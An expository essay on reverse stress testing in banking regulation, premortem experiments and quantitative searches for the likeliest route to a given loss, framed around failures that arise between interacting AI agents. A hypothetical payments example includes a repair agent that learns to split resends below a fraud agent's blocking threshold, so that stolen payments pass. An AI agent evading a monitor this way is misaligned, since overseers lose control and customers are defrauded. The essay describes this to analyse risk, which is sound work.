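# Reverse stress testing and unforeseen failures among interacting AI systems

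## What a reverse stress test is, and three ways a failure can be unforeseen

In a stress test, a bank or its supervisor estimates how the bank would fare in bad conditions. In most stress tests, the analysts start with a scenario, such as a recession, and work out the damage. In a reverse stress test, they start with the damage, usually the failure of the whole bank, and look for events that could cause it. Supervisors in the United Kingdom and on the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank regulation, have asked banks for reverse stress tests since 2009, and the European Central Bank ran one with 110 banks in 2026.

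Suppose a bank has a CET1 ratio of 14%. CET1 (Common Equity Tier 1) is a bank's highest-quality capital, chiefly shareholders' money and retained profits, and the ratio is that capital as a share of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. In a forward test, analysts might assume that house prices fall by 30% and unemployment doubles, estimate how many mortgages go bad, and find that the ratio falls to 10%. In a reverse test, they would start with the ratio at 5%, or with all the large depositors gone within a week, and ask what could have caused it. Possible causes include a deeper recession, the same recession combined with a large fraud, or two major borrowers defaulting in one quarter.

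Let L(s) be the bank's loss in scenario s. A forward test computes L(s) for one chosen scenario. A reverse test looks for scenarios in the set {s : L(s) ≥ L*}, where L* is the loss that would make the bank fail. This set is usually enormous, so somebody has to decide which scenarios in it deserve attention. The set also leaves out anything missing from the list of possible scenarios or from the formula for L.

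Companies now let AI systems act on one another's outputs, and a group of them can fail in ways nobody wrote down beforehand. It is unclear whether a search that starts from the failure can find those ways, or only the ones analysts already had in mind.

### How the requirement took shape

Reverse stress testing predates the financial crisis of 2008. *Stress Testing A Regulators View* (Brough, 2017) recounts that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's regulator of banks, insurers and markets, had listed it among three types of stress test in a 2005 discussion paper. Its purpose was to explore a firm's "point of failure". An industry group on counterparty risk recommended the exercise in August 2008, and late that year the FSA proposed to make it compulsory. According to the news report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA warned that a general loss of market confidence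 could put a firm's survival at risk even while the firm held adequate regulatory capital.

The Basel Committee was the first to act, in May 2009, after a crisis far worse than most banks' own stress tests had indicated. Principle 9 of its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) asked banks to determine which scenarios could challenge their viability and "thereby uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks".

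That claim is ambitious and loosely worded. In banking, "risks" are usually categories such as credit risk, market risk and liquidity risk. An interaction among them, such as a fall in bond prices that makes it harder for a bank to borrow, can happen inside one bank's books. The reactions of other firms were covered separately in Principle 8, under which banks should aim to take account of system-wide interactions and feedback effects in their scenarios generally. Still, the Basel Committee went further in its commentary on Principle 9. It wrote that a reverse test leads banks to consider events with "contagion and systemic implications". For example, a bank with large holdings of complex structured credit (securities built from pools of loans) could have asked what would produce losses on the scale of the crisis, and then checked whether its hedges would hold in a market with few buyers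 and shaky counterparties. The Committee thought the exercise most useful for new products and markets, which had short records, and for business lines that the usual models rated as exceptionally, perhaps implausibly, profitable for their risk.

The FSA announced its final policy on 11 December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply, as Langton (2009) reported that day in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*. Paul Sharma, its director of prudential policy, said it was essential that firms "identify what could cause their business to fail" (*FSA Enhances Stress Testing Regime*, Global Custodian). The FSA meant the test mainly to improve planning and risk management, and only secondarily to inform decisions about capital, according to Hamilton (2010) in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*.

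The binding text was SYSC 20, a chapter of the FSA's handbook. It remains in the online rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that has supervised banks since 2013, as *Reverse stress testing*. The chapter required a firm to "reverse stress test its business plan", meaning to test the plan to failure. The firm had to identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they were. If the risk of failure exceeded the firm's risk appetite, the firm had to take steps to prevent or reduce that risk. Senior management or the board had to approve the results at least once a year. The chapter covered banks, building societies, most insurers and the larger investment firms, including any with at least £10 billion under management.

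### The FSA's method

The fullest account of how a firm should search for such scenarios is the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to questions that firms had raised at meetings during 2010. A real failure runs from cause to consequence to impact. For example, the market notices that a firm has lent too much to a risky sector, counterparties refuse to deal with it, and its revenue dries up. In the exercise, a firm could start building the scenario from any of those points. It was to gather a wide range of plausible events, or "confluences of events", and narrow them down to those most likely to make the business fail. These could unfold over three to five years or be as quick as the discovery of a large internal fraud. Excessive caution also qualified, if the firm lost so much business through it that it could not continue.

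A scenario counted only if the firm still failed after its managers had used every remedy available at the time. The firm was then expected to identify which remedies it could strengthen or add so that it would survive the same events.

The FSA wanted the scenarios that were most likely given that the business had failed, whatever their absolute odds. A ranking was enough for this, and the FSA did not want probabilities. If a scenario s is certain to end in failure, its probability given failure is P(s)/P(failure). Since P(failure) is the same for every such scenario, ranking them by P(s) gives the same order as ranking them by their probability given failure.

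However, eliminating scenarios that seem too unlikely can discard the failures nobody expects, so one would want to look for those failures among the dismissed scenarios. Firms did not have to document these scenarios, although the FSA suggested that they might wish to keep a record for later rounds.

Firms were to submit the test with their internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), a bank's own written assessment, updated at least once a year, of how much capital its risks require. The FSA undertook not to impose extra capital requirements directly because of the results, though a test that exposed poor oversight might lead to them indirectly. This removed at least one reason for firms to withhold their worst scenarios. The FSA also said it might compare submissions across firms to look for a single event that would cause several of them to fail. Its example was the collapse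 of a company that provides an outsourced service to many users. Each user could discover its own dependence on the provider, but only someone with all the submissions could see how many others shared it.

### The present texts

The UK rule has barely changed. The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), the chapter that took over the rule for banks in August 2015, repeats the duties in SYSC 20 almost word for word. The PRA explains them in *SS31/15* (2015), a supervisory statement whose latest version dates from July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FSA wrote in SYSC 20 that a firm "should" consider scenarios in which the failure of a major counterparty, or market disruption after a major participant fails, causes the firm to fail, but the PRA now writes that a firm "could" consider them.

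The paragraph was guidance in both versions, so the change doesn't free any firm from a binding duty. But it is the only place in either chapter where the regulator prompts a firm to consider that other firms' failures could cause its own. Even there, the paragraph treats another firm's collapse as an external event, and neither regulator asked whether the bank's own defensive moves might have helped cause it.

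The Basel Committee's guidance has become shorter. The Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the 2009 document with high-level principles, which form the basis of a chapter, *Stress testing* (2026), in a consolidated set of guidelines. The Committee published the set in draft in February 2026 and planned to finalise it in the second half of the year, according to its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026). A reverse stress test still means defining an adverse outcome for an institution and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. Its stated use is to help banks identify their "core vulnerabilities".

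The current chapter omits the 2009 promise about interactions among risks and contains no claim that reverse testing uncovers interactions of any kind. Its general advice on building models still covers interactions between types of risk, and under it the authorities may now include feedback across the financial system in their own tests. In a press release on the consolidation, the Basel Committee (2026) said that it had cut its guidance by about 75% and did not intend to introduce new expectations. It may therefore have removed the promise only to shorten the text, so the omission is weak evidence that the Committee changed its mind. The Basel guidelines do not bind anyone until national authorities adopt them, because the Committee's decisions have no legal force.

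### What counts as failure

A backward search needs an endpoint, and the Basel and UK texts use different ones. The Basel examples are a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency and illiquidity, all conditions of the bank's own finances. Under the UK definition, which the PRA has kept from SYSC 20, a business plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can therefore no longer carry on its business. Most of its counterparties might refuse to deal with it or try to end their contracts, or its shareholders might refuse to put in new capital. The PRA says this can happen "well before the firm's financial resources are exhausted". For insurers, the March 2011 draft of the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) lists even earlier triggers that might start an unstoppable decline, such as an adverse audit opinion or loss of authorisation.

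So the UK version defines failure by how other people react. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 12% fails under this definition if enough of its lenders leave, and some may leave only because they expect others to. A firm's scenario must therefore assume something about how outsiders respond, but the firm can simply write "confidence collapses" in the last line without asking who acted first or why.

### Failures that arise between AI systems

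An interaction failure arises from how several systems or firms respond to one another, though each may work as designed. Suppose a payments company runs two AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each step. One guards against fraud and is instructed to block any access key that sends an unusual burst of payment requests. The other keeps the service running and is instructed to issue a new key and resend any waiting requests when payments stop going through.

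A network fault holds up payments for two minutes. The repair agent issues a new key and resends the backlog all at once. The fraud agent detects a burst of payments from an unfamiliar key and blocks the key. More payments pile up, the repair agent issues another key, and the next burst is larger. Fifteen minutes later the company cannot pay anyone, although the network fault is long over. Both agents have followed their instructions exactly, and an engineer who tested either one alone would have passed it.

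Everyone at the company would call this unforeseen, but they could mean quite different things by it.

The failure may have been an unnoticed combination, whose parts people know but nobody has put together. The network team knows that short faults happen most weeks, the operations team wrote the rule about resending, and the fraud team chose the threshold for a block. The company's files contain everything needed to predict the outage, but the information is split across three folders.

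Or it may have been an unmodelled reaction, a response by another firm or system that the analysts know is possible but leave out of the analysis. Here they know that the repair agent responds to a block with a new key, but they test the fraud agent on last month's recorded traffic, which does not change when the agent blocks some of it. This is the fixed-reaction assumption, that other firms or systems do not change their behaviour in response to the shock or to one's own actions. It is often a reasonable shortcut, but in this case it leaves out the loop that stops the service.

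An unconceived mechanism is a way of failing that nobody doing the analysis has thought of. Examples are awkward, because anyone who can write one down has conceived of it, but the company's analysts might have missed something like the following. The repair agent reads the fraud agent's log for clues about what went wrong. Over some weeks it comes to split its resends into small batches that stay under the blocking threshold, and stolen payments start to go through with the honest ones. Analysts who had only ever thought of the log as a record, and never as a channel from one agent to the other, would not have this on any list. Rearranging the items that were on their list would not produce it either. (Another team, with a different history of incidents, might have spotted it at once. What counts as unconceived depends on who is in the room.)

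Backward search need not help equally with all three kinds of unforeseen failure. Starting from "nobody can be paid" prompts analysts to combine known parts that had been considered separately, which is roughly what the FSA wanted when it referred to confluences of events. For reactions, the result depends on whether analysts let the other systems respond during the search, and they can hold those systems fixed as easily in a backward search as in a forward one. If nobody has conceived of the mechanism, it is hard to say what analysts would search through.

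There are roughly four views on reverse stress testing. Supervisors argue that when managers have to assume the firm has failed, they stop debating whether it could fail and consider a wider range of causes. Quantitative modellers prefer to compute the most likely combination of shocks that would produce a given loss. Sceptics argue that searching backward from a failure, however it is done, finds only causes that someone has already thought of. Advocates of resilience would focus on setting an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to an important service that a firm may allow, and on staying within it whatever the cause.

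## The supervisors' case that assuming failure widens what managers consider

The supervisors' case begins with how mild banks' ordinary stress tests had been. When the Basel Committee reviewed these tests in 2009, it found that the scenarios banks had called "severe" before the crisis typically cost no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. By that standard, a bank that earned £4 billion a year and held £40 billion of capital would have counted a £1 billion loss as severe, though it was only 2.5% of the bank's capital.

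The models were part of the problem because they assumed that past statistical relationships would continue, and after a long calm the data contained few bad years. Risk managers at many banks also struggled to get senior managers to accept harsher scenarios, and boards often dismissed extreme or innovative ones as implausible. The Committee warned that after long good periods, a "fading memory" of bad ones can lead to complacency and to banks charging too little for risk. Economists call this disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare disaster as the last one recedes.

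A director who reasons this way has some evidence, because fifteen years without a crash suggests that crashes are rare, but the evidence is weak. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 30 each year, fifteen years will pass without one about 60% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 15, that will still happen more than a third of the time. The record therefore gives little reason to choose one rate over the other, and a board that prefers the lower one can go on believing it.

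Banks also left out how other market participants would react. In the Committee's account of the crisis, mortgage defaults helped pull down the prices of collateralised debt obligations, securities that pool many debts and pay investors in order of priority. The falling prices exposed defects in banks' pricing models, so investors no longer knew what the securities were worth and pulled back. Banks were left with loans they had meant to package and sell. Since nobody could tell who ultimately owned the bad assets, banks grew unwilling to lend to one another and hoarded cash. Investors who needed to cut their risks sold whatever they still could, which spread the trouble well beyond mortgages.

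Most of those steps were sensible for whoever took them, so this was an interaction failure. For the banks it was largely an unmodelled reaction, because they knew that lenders can withdraw and markets can dry up but had left those responses out of their tests.

Risks also combined unnoticed within single banks. At some banks, retail lenders were cutting back on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit records, while traders stayed optimistic about securities backed by the same kind of loan. The Committee thought a proper firm-wide test would have drawn on both groups, and that the lenders' caution should have tempered the traders' optimism.

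### How fixing the outcome changes the argument

Suppose a risk manager in 2006 brings the board a scenario in which house prices fall by a third and banks stop lending to one another. In a forward test, the directors can ask how likely that is. The risk manager can only answer that it is very unlikely and that nobody can estimate the probability, so the directors ask for a more realistic scenario. The risk manager reduces the fall to 10%, which lowers the estimated loss, so the estimate ends up depending on what the board was willing to believe.

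A reverse test starts by assuming a loss that makes the bank fail, and the board can't argue for a smaller one. The directors have to explain what could cause it, so objecting that banks like this one don't fail doesn't answer the question. A director who finds the proposed cause far-fetched would naturally suggest a more plausible one, which gets the board discussing causes. Likelihood still matters, since the FSA wanted firms to look for the most likely routes to failure. But the directors have to compare the routes and can't dismiss them all as unlikely.

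The assumption also makes it easier for people to speak up. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for project teams that closely resembles the reverse stress test. Before work starts, the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what "did go wrong", instead of what might. One of Klein's cases, retold in *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, concerned software for military planners of air campaigns. During the exercise, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

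The Committee conceded that before the crisis most senior managers had seen little value in this kind of analysis, because the event had only a remote chance of happening. A board that has to assume failure during the exercise can still dismiss the exercise for the same reason and sign whatever the risk department writes. By 2009 banks were telling the Committee that they needed such tests, and some said they had used them successfully to identify concentrations of risk. But bank failure was easy to believe in that year, and disaster myopia should reduce interest in reverse tests much as it made forward tests less severe. This is a good argument for making the exercise compulsory and annual, as the UK did, although a rule can't make managers take it seriously.

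### The structured-credit example, with numbers

The Basel Committee gave no figures for its example of a bank with large structured-credit holdings, so the ones here are invented. The bank owns $30 billion of highly rated mortgage securities. It has bought protection on $25 billion of them from a monoline, an insurer that specialises in guaranteeing debts. A loss of $8 billion would make the bank fail.

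A forward test that marks the securities down by 10% gives a loss of $3 billion, of which the insurer covers $2.5 billion. The bank loses the remaining $500 million and passes comfortably.

A reverse stress test starts from the $8 billion loss that would sink the bank. If the insurer pays in full, the bank can lose only the $5 billion it left uninsured, even if every security becomes worthless. These securities can therefore sink the bank on their own only if the insurer doesn't pay in full. If the insurer pays nothing, a fall of about 27% in their value is enough.

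Given this arithmetic, the analysts turn directly to the hedge, which the forward test had assumed would pay. They ask what would stop the insurer from paying just when mortgage securities have lost a quarter of their value. A likely answer is the same mortgage losses, if the insurer has sold similar protection to many other banks. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for cases like this, where a counterparty gets weaker just as it owes more. The Committee noted that this happened to the monoline insurers, whose own credit deteriorated while debts on which they had sold protection were going bad.

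The analysts could then consider the other ways to reduce the bank's exposure. Selling the securities requires buyers, and banks' tests had assumed that any shortage of buyers would be brief. Betting against a mortgage index works only if the index falls along with the bank's particular securities, and many tests had ignored the chance that it wouldn't.

How much this uncovers depends on where the analysts stop. The insurer's failure is a combination nobody had noticed, since the traders knew the securities, the credit team knew the insurer, and starting from a fixed loss meant somebody had to connect the two. To discover how other firms would react, the analysts would also have to ask why there are no buyers. Perhaps other banks have done the same calculations and are selling the same securities. The exercise doesn't require anyone to ask that, so the Committee qualified its claim, saying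 the test can reveal hidden vulnerabilities "given the appropriate judgments". The Committee also already knew the answer when it wrote the example. A bank that asked the same question in 2006 might have blamed a rogue trader and looked no further.

### The 1989 experiments and the 30% figure

The supervisors' case depends on the psychological claim that people find more causes when they take the outcome as given. The usual evidence is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means looking back on an event that has not happened yet. According to *The premortem*, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur.

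"It has happened" differs from "it may happen" in both certainty and the direction in which a person looks, and these can vary separately. A person can look forward with certainty ("The bank will certainly fail next year; why?") or look back without it ("The bank may have failed last year; if it did, why?"). *The premortem* attributes the gain to treating the event as certain instead of possible, although popular accounts emphasize the imaginary time travel. That explanation would support the supervisors' case, because a reverse stress test treats the failure as certain by design, without requiring directors to pretend that it is next year.

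Klein's article made the 30% figure famous but stated it too strongly, claiming that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem* points out that the 1989 experimenters counted reasons and did not assess their quality. Their paper therefore doesn't support the word "correctly". Someone who would have listed ten reasons lists thirteen, and the extra three could include the one that matters or could be rewordings of the first ten. In the 1989 paper, the three psychologists wrote more cautiously that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making", a passage quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *The merits of thinking the unthinkable* (2012).

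Thirteen reasons are still more useful to a supervisor than ten, if someone reads them. But showing that a longer list is more likely to include the right reason requires separate evidence, and the later studies provide only a little.

### Trials of the premortem

In Klein's procedure, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading one reason aloud, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing privately and taking turns might draw out more ideas even without the imagined failure, so a trial that compares the whole procedure with ordinary brainstorming can't easily show which part produced any extra ideas.

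Several trials measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The students used a premortem, one of three other ways of criticising a plan, or no method at all. As *The premortem* reports, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. (Klein was testing his own invention, though later work without him found a similar effect.)

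In a small follow-up reported in *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than those who did the unrelated task. The students who imagined success had also pictured a future with a settled outcome, so doing that was not enough by itself to lower confidence. In a second experiment, with 43 students, there was no significant difference between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups.

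Lower confidence would have been good for the boards that the Basel Committee described, but it helps only where confidence was too high. A change in confidence also doesn't show whether anyone has found a real cause. Keysor and colleagues left the students' reasons and solutions for later study.

Dickinson's *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018) summarises a 2009 experiment in which Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa asked 111 auditors from a large accounting firm to think of ways a client might commit fraud. The premortem produced more and better ideas than brainstorming did. Dickinson also describes a 2014 cybersecurity study by Shamal Faily and colleagues, in which people with no background in information technology could readily contribute. This fits the supervisors' hope that different departments will pool what they know.

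Gallop's comparison of the premortem with brainstorming, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, comes closest to testing whether people find the true cause. *The premortem* reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Because the scenario came from a historical case, the panel could also check which teams had named the serious risks that people at the time had missed.

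The premortem teams produced more risks that scored well on both measures, and they were better at naming the ones from the historical case. This is much stronger evidence for the supervisors than a count of reasons, but it comes from one experiment with about twenty teams, on a single weapon. The participants were experts on projects of that kind, and the risks were ones an expert could think of in 45 minutes. Neither group's results would include a mechanism that no participant could have conceived.

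Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina and concluded that the technique is far better at drawing out risks. That conclusion is not a neutral judgment, though, because it comes from people who had long used the method.

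*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a less welcome result from three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, as in the earlier work, but they also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, especially compared with people who had imagined success.

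Some of this focus on outside causes may be fair, since people who bet on a basketball game don't control the score. It is harder to excuse for a health goal. If bank managers do the same, their reverse stress tests will fill up with recessions, hackers and panicking depositors, and will cover little of what the bank itself did to make things worse. That would be a serious gap for interaction failures in particular, because in a feedback loop the bank's own response is part of the cause, and it is the part managers could change most easily.

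### Whether better preparation is enough

Supervisors can reply that a firm can benefit from reverse stress testing without naming the true cause of a later failure. MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing* reported that Paul Sharma of the FSA wanted firms to use their findings to ensure that risks were "sufficiently well-understood and appropriately managed". A firm can meet that standard without having imagined the event that eventually harms it.

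Imagining a failure can help even if managers get its cause wrong, as long as the preparation doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose a bank imagines that a fraud scandal drives away its depositors within a week, and it arranges in advance to borrow £10 billion from the central bank against its assets. If the depositors instead leave two years later because of a false rumour, the bank can still use the money.

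Other preparations help only in the scenario they were designed for. The bank with the mortgage securities might decide that its insurer is too weak and switch to a stronger one, which has guaranteed the same sort of mortgages for a dozen other banks. The Committee recognized this problem in its guidance on hedging, which told banks to test their protection in conditions where many institutions might be pursuing similar strategies at once. If a bank assumes its own failure but holds other institutions' plans fixed, it may choose a remedy that works only if the others don't need it at the same time.

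Preparation can even make the failure worse. At the payments company where a loop between the fraud agent and the repair agent caused an outage, managers who started by assuming "nobody can be paid" might well decide to let the repair agent issue new keys faster. That would shorten most ordinary outages, but it would also speed up the loop.

The evidence on whether people prepare better is mixed. In Gallop's experiment, the premortem teams made more effective changes to the plan. Dickinson reports a 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in which teams that had done a premortem took early action to improve their results. But Gandhi and colleagues found no difference in whether people acted to improve their results.

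In the flu-plan experiment, the premortem group's confidence also rose more than any other group's once the students had written down solutions. That rise was justified if the solutions were good, but if they addressed the wrong causes, the students had regained trust in a plan that was no safer. A board that has just approved its remedies for an imagined failure could easily make the same mistake.

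## The modellers' case for computing the likeliest route to a given loss

In Gallop's torpedo experiment, each team had 45 minutes and could use only what its members knew. Quantitative modellers think a computer can consider many more possibilities. A bank's losses may depend on hundreds of interest rates, exchange rates and prices, and a committee can discuss only a few scenarios for how these might move together. A computer can compare all the combinations a model allows and find the most probable one that causes a given loss, which may be one no committee would propose.

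### The calculation

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a list of risk factors, such as the fall in property prices and the rise in interest rates over the next year. As before, L(x) is the bank's loss, and the bank fails if it loses l or more. The modeller looks for the most probable x among all those with L(x) ≥ l. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, define reverse stress testing as this problem. ("Most probable" means having the highest probability density, since any one exact combination of values has a probability of zero.)

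The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose the loss is linear, L(x) = w′x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, so each weight wᵢ is the loss from a one-unit move in factor xᵢ. Suppose the factors follow a normal distribution with averages of zero and covariance matrix S, a table of how much each factor varies and how closely each pair moves together. Their joint density is then proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d² = x′S⁻¹x.

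Statisticians call d the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how many standard deviations a scenario lies from the average, after allowing for correlation. If two factors usually rise together, a scenario in which both rise is closer to the average than one in which the first rises and the second falls by the same amounts.

The likeliest failure is therefore the x with the smallest d² that still satisfies w′x ≥ l. Its loss must equal l, because a scenario with a larger loss could move a little closer to the average and still sink the bank. At the nearest point, the curve of equal density just touches the line w′x = l, which means that S⁻¹x = λw for some number λ. So x = λSw, and putting this into w′x = l gives λ = l / (w′Sw). The answer is

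x* = l S w / (w′S w), at distance l / √(w′S w).

√(w′Sw) is the standard deviation of the bank's loss, so the distance is the number of standard deviations the loss must move before the bank fails.

For example, a lender's loss in hundreds of millions of pounds might be 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a fall in property prices and x₂ is a rise in interest rates, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.5. The lender fails at a loss of 10, or £1 billion. Then Sw = (3.5, 2.5) and w′Sw = 13, so x* is about (2.69, 1.92), at a distance of 2.77. The most likely route to failure is therefore a fall in property prices of about 2.69 standard deviations combined with a rise in interest rates of about 1.92.

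A committee might instead have chosen a property crash of 3.33 standard deviations with interest rates unchanged, because property matters three times as much as rates to this lender. That scenario also loses £1 billion, but its distance of 3.85 makes it about 35 times less probable than the likeliest route. Rates tend to rise when property falls, and a scenario that includes that rise reaches the same loss with a smaller crash.

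### What happens when the formula leaves something out

Now suppose the two shocks make each other worse. Higher rates push more borrowers into default, and lower property prices reduce what the lender recovers from each one. We can include this simply by adding the product of the two factors, which makes the loss 3x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The earlier formula no longer applies, but a numerical search finds the likeliest failure near (1.84, 1.58), at a distance of about 2.0.

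| Scenario (x₁, x₂) | Loss from 3x₁ + x₂ | Loss with x₁x₂ added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.33, 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.85 |
| (2.00, 4.00) | 10.0 | 18.0 | 4.00 |
| (2.69, 1.92) | 10.0 | 15.2 | 2.77 |
| (1.84, 1.58) | 7.1 | 10.0 | 1.99 |

A modeller who leaves out the product will calculate a loss of 7.1 at (1.84, 1.58) and conclude that the lender survives. On that model the chance of failure is about 0.3%, when it is really about 2%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the search had already found the exact answer for the model without the product.

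With the product included, the search shows that two moderate shocks, each under two standard deviations, are enough to make the lender fail. The property team and the interest-rate team might each have dismissed a shock of that size, so this is the kind of unnoticed combination that supervisors hoped reverse tests would find. But the search can only find causes that are already in the model. Someone has to know that defaults and recoveries affect each other and add the product to the formula. The same goes for reactions by other firms, such as forced sales that push property prices down further, which some later searches include.

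### How modellers judge what is plausible

Much of this mathematics grew out of a closely related problem, in which the modeller limits how implausible a scenario may be and searches for the worst loss within that limit. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measured implausibility by Mahalanobis distance. They tested the method on a hypothetical €1 million portfolio of Swiss franc loans to 100 borrowers whose home currency was the euro.

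They began with a 3% fall in GDP, the sort of scenario a committee might choose. For the riskier of two groups of borrowers, this cut the bank's expected profit only from €16,001 to €15,950. They then used a computer to find an equally plausible scenario, by their measure, that produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required against the loans. The main cause was a sharp rise in the franc, which made the loans more expensive to repay.

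Even without the search, most bankers would probably have named the franc as the main danger in lending francs to people with euros. The search added the size of the loss and the share of it that came from factors moving together. When Breuer and colleagues limited the search to four standard deviations and moved each factor alone to its worst-case value, the separate losses added up to about 65% of the total. The other 35% came from joint moves. In the lender example above, the separate losses add up to 71% of the total, and the product term accounts for the other 29%.

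Their results for the safer borrowers are a good argument for starting from the loss. With a limit of four standard deviations, the worst case was a weaker franc, which reduced the euro value of the bank's margin but still left a profit of €13,859. With a limit of six, the worst case was a much stronger franc and a loss of €135,203. A modeller who chose the tighter limit would have worried about the wrong direction. A reverse search for a loss that exceeds the bank's capital would have led directly to the stronger franc, because a weaker one only reduces the profit.

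Breuer and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the method misses no harmful but plausible scenario "in a model of portfolio risk". In their conclusion they dropped that qualification and wrote that "no harmful scenarios are missed", which is too strong. Their model rated a 3% fall in GDP as a move of 5.42 standard deviations, which under a normal distribution should happen about one year in 30 million. Several European economies shrank by more than 3% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. So the measure of plausibility can be badly wrong even when the search is flawless, and fitting a model to data from calm periods can build in the same disaster myopia that afflicted boards.

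An older approach looked for the worst loss within the smallest region that contained, say, 95% of the probability. Its result depends on the number of risk factors in the model. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who study the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310 because of a finer breakdown of interest rates. The second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. Limiting the distance instead of the probability removes this dependence.

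McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, used another measure, half-space depth, to test insurers. A scenario's depth is the smallest probability that lies on one side of any straight line through it (or flat plane, with more than two factors). Depth is greatest near the middle of the distribution and falls towards the edge. In slides on the work, *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*, McNeil (2012) describes a reverse test as a search for "the most plausible ways of being ruined", with plausibility measured by either density or depth.

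For normal distributions and their close relatives, both measures rank scenarios in the same order, but they can disagree sharply for other distributions. If two losses are independent and each follows an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls from there, the point where both losses are zero has the greatest density but zero depth. McNeil illustrated the idea with textbook distributions of this kind, so the examples included no real scenario that could have surprised anyone. McNeil also warns in the slides that linear losses and these convenient distributions are both "unlikely to hold in practice".

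### Working from past losses

The normal distribution is a poor model of crises, in which market prices often crash together. Even when two factors are strongly correlated, it implies that, given an extreme move in one, the chance of an equally extreme move in the other shrinks toward zero as the moves get larger. Glasserman and colleagues therefore worked mainly from the historical record.

Their method keeps only the periods in which the portfolio lost at least l and averages each risk factor over them. It then uses a technique called empirical likelihood, which reweights the observations, to estimate how uncertain that average is. Finally, it scales the average down, because most losses in those periods exceed l, while the likeliest failure only just reaches it. For typical market data the scaling factor is between 0.80 and 0.86.

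They applied this method to a basket of currencies measured against the US dollar, half in British pounds and the rest split evenly among the Australian dollar, the euro, the yen and the Swiss franc. Using monthly data from 2000 to 2011, they looked for the most likely combination of currency moves that would produce one of the worst 5% of losses. In the scenario they found, the Australian dollar fell by 5.6%, the pound by 4.4%, the euro by 4.1% and the franc by 4.0%, while the yen rose by 1.0%.

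The yen is the exception, because a rise in the yen is a gain for this basket. In the data, the pound's largest falls coincided with a rising yen, whereas a committee designing a bad month would probably have made all five currencies fall. This is the sort of combination that modellers promise to find, though it is only mildly surprising and a currency trader may well have known the pattern. Glasserman and colleagues also found that the yen's movements varied widely when the pound fell, and warned that relying on even the likeliest scenario could mislead.

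The worst 5% of those months are only about seven observations, very few for five currencies. The method's region is meant to contain the true scenario 95% of the time, but in simulations with five factors and ten extreme observations, it did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With 500 extreme observations the figure was close to 95%, but few portfolios have had that many extreme losses.

A worse difficulty arises in reverse stress testing as supervisors define it, because the method requires past losses of at least l, and a bank still in business has no record of the loss that would sink it. Glasserman and colleagues suggest estimating the average at a series of smaller losses and extrapolating, or using simulated data. Either remedy brings back assumptions that the historical method was meant to avoid.

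### Several routes to the same loss

Many scenarios can produce the same loss. In the first lender example, every point on the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 10 gives a loss of £1 billion. With 100 factors, there would be 99 independent ways to change the scenario without changing the loss. Choosing the most probable point selects a single scenario when the probability density falls smoothly on both sides of it.

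But failures can also lie in separate places. In the second example, the lender also fails if both factors become negative enough, because the product term is then positive. The nearest such failure is about 6.6 standard deviations away, too far to matter. In an actual portfolio, the second route may be almost as near as the first.

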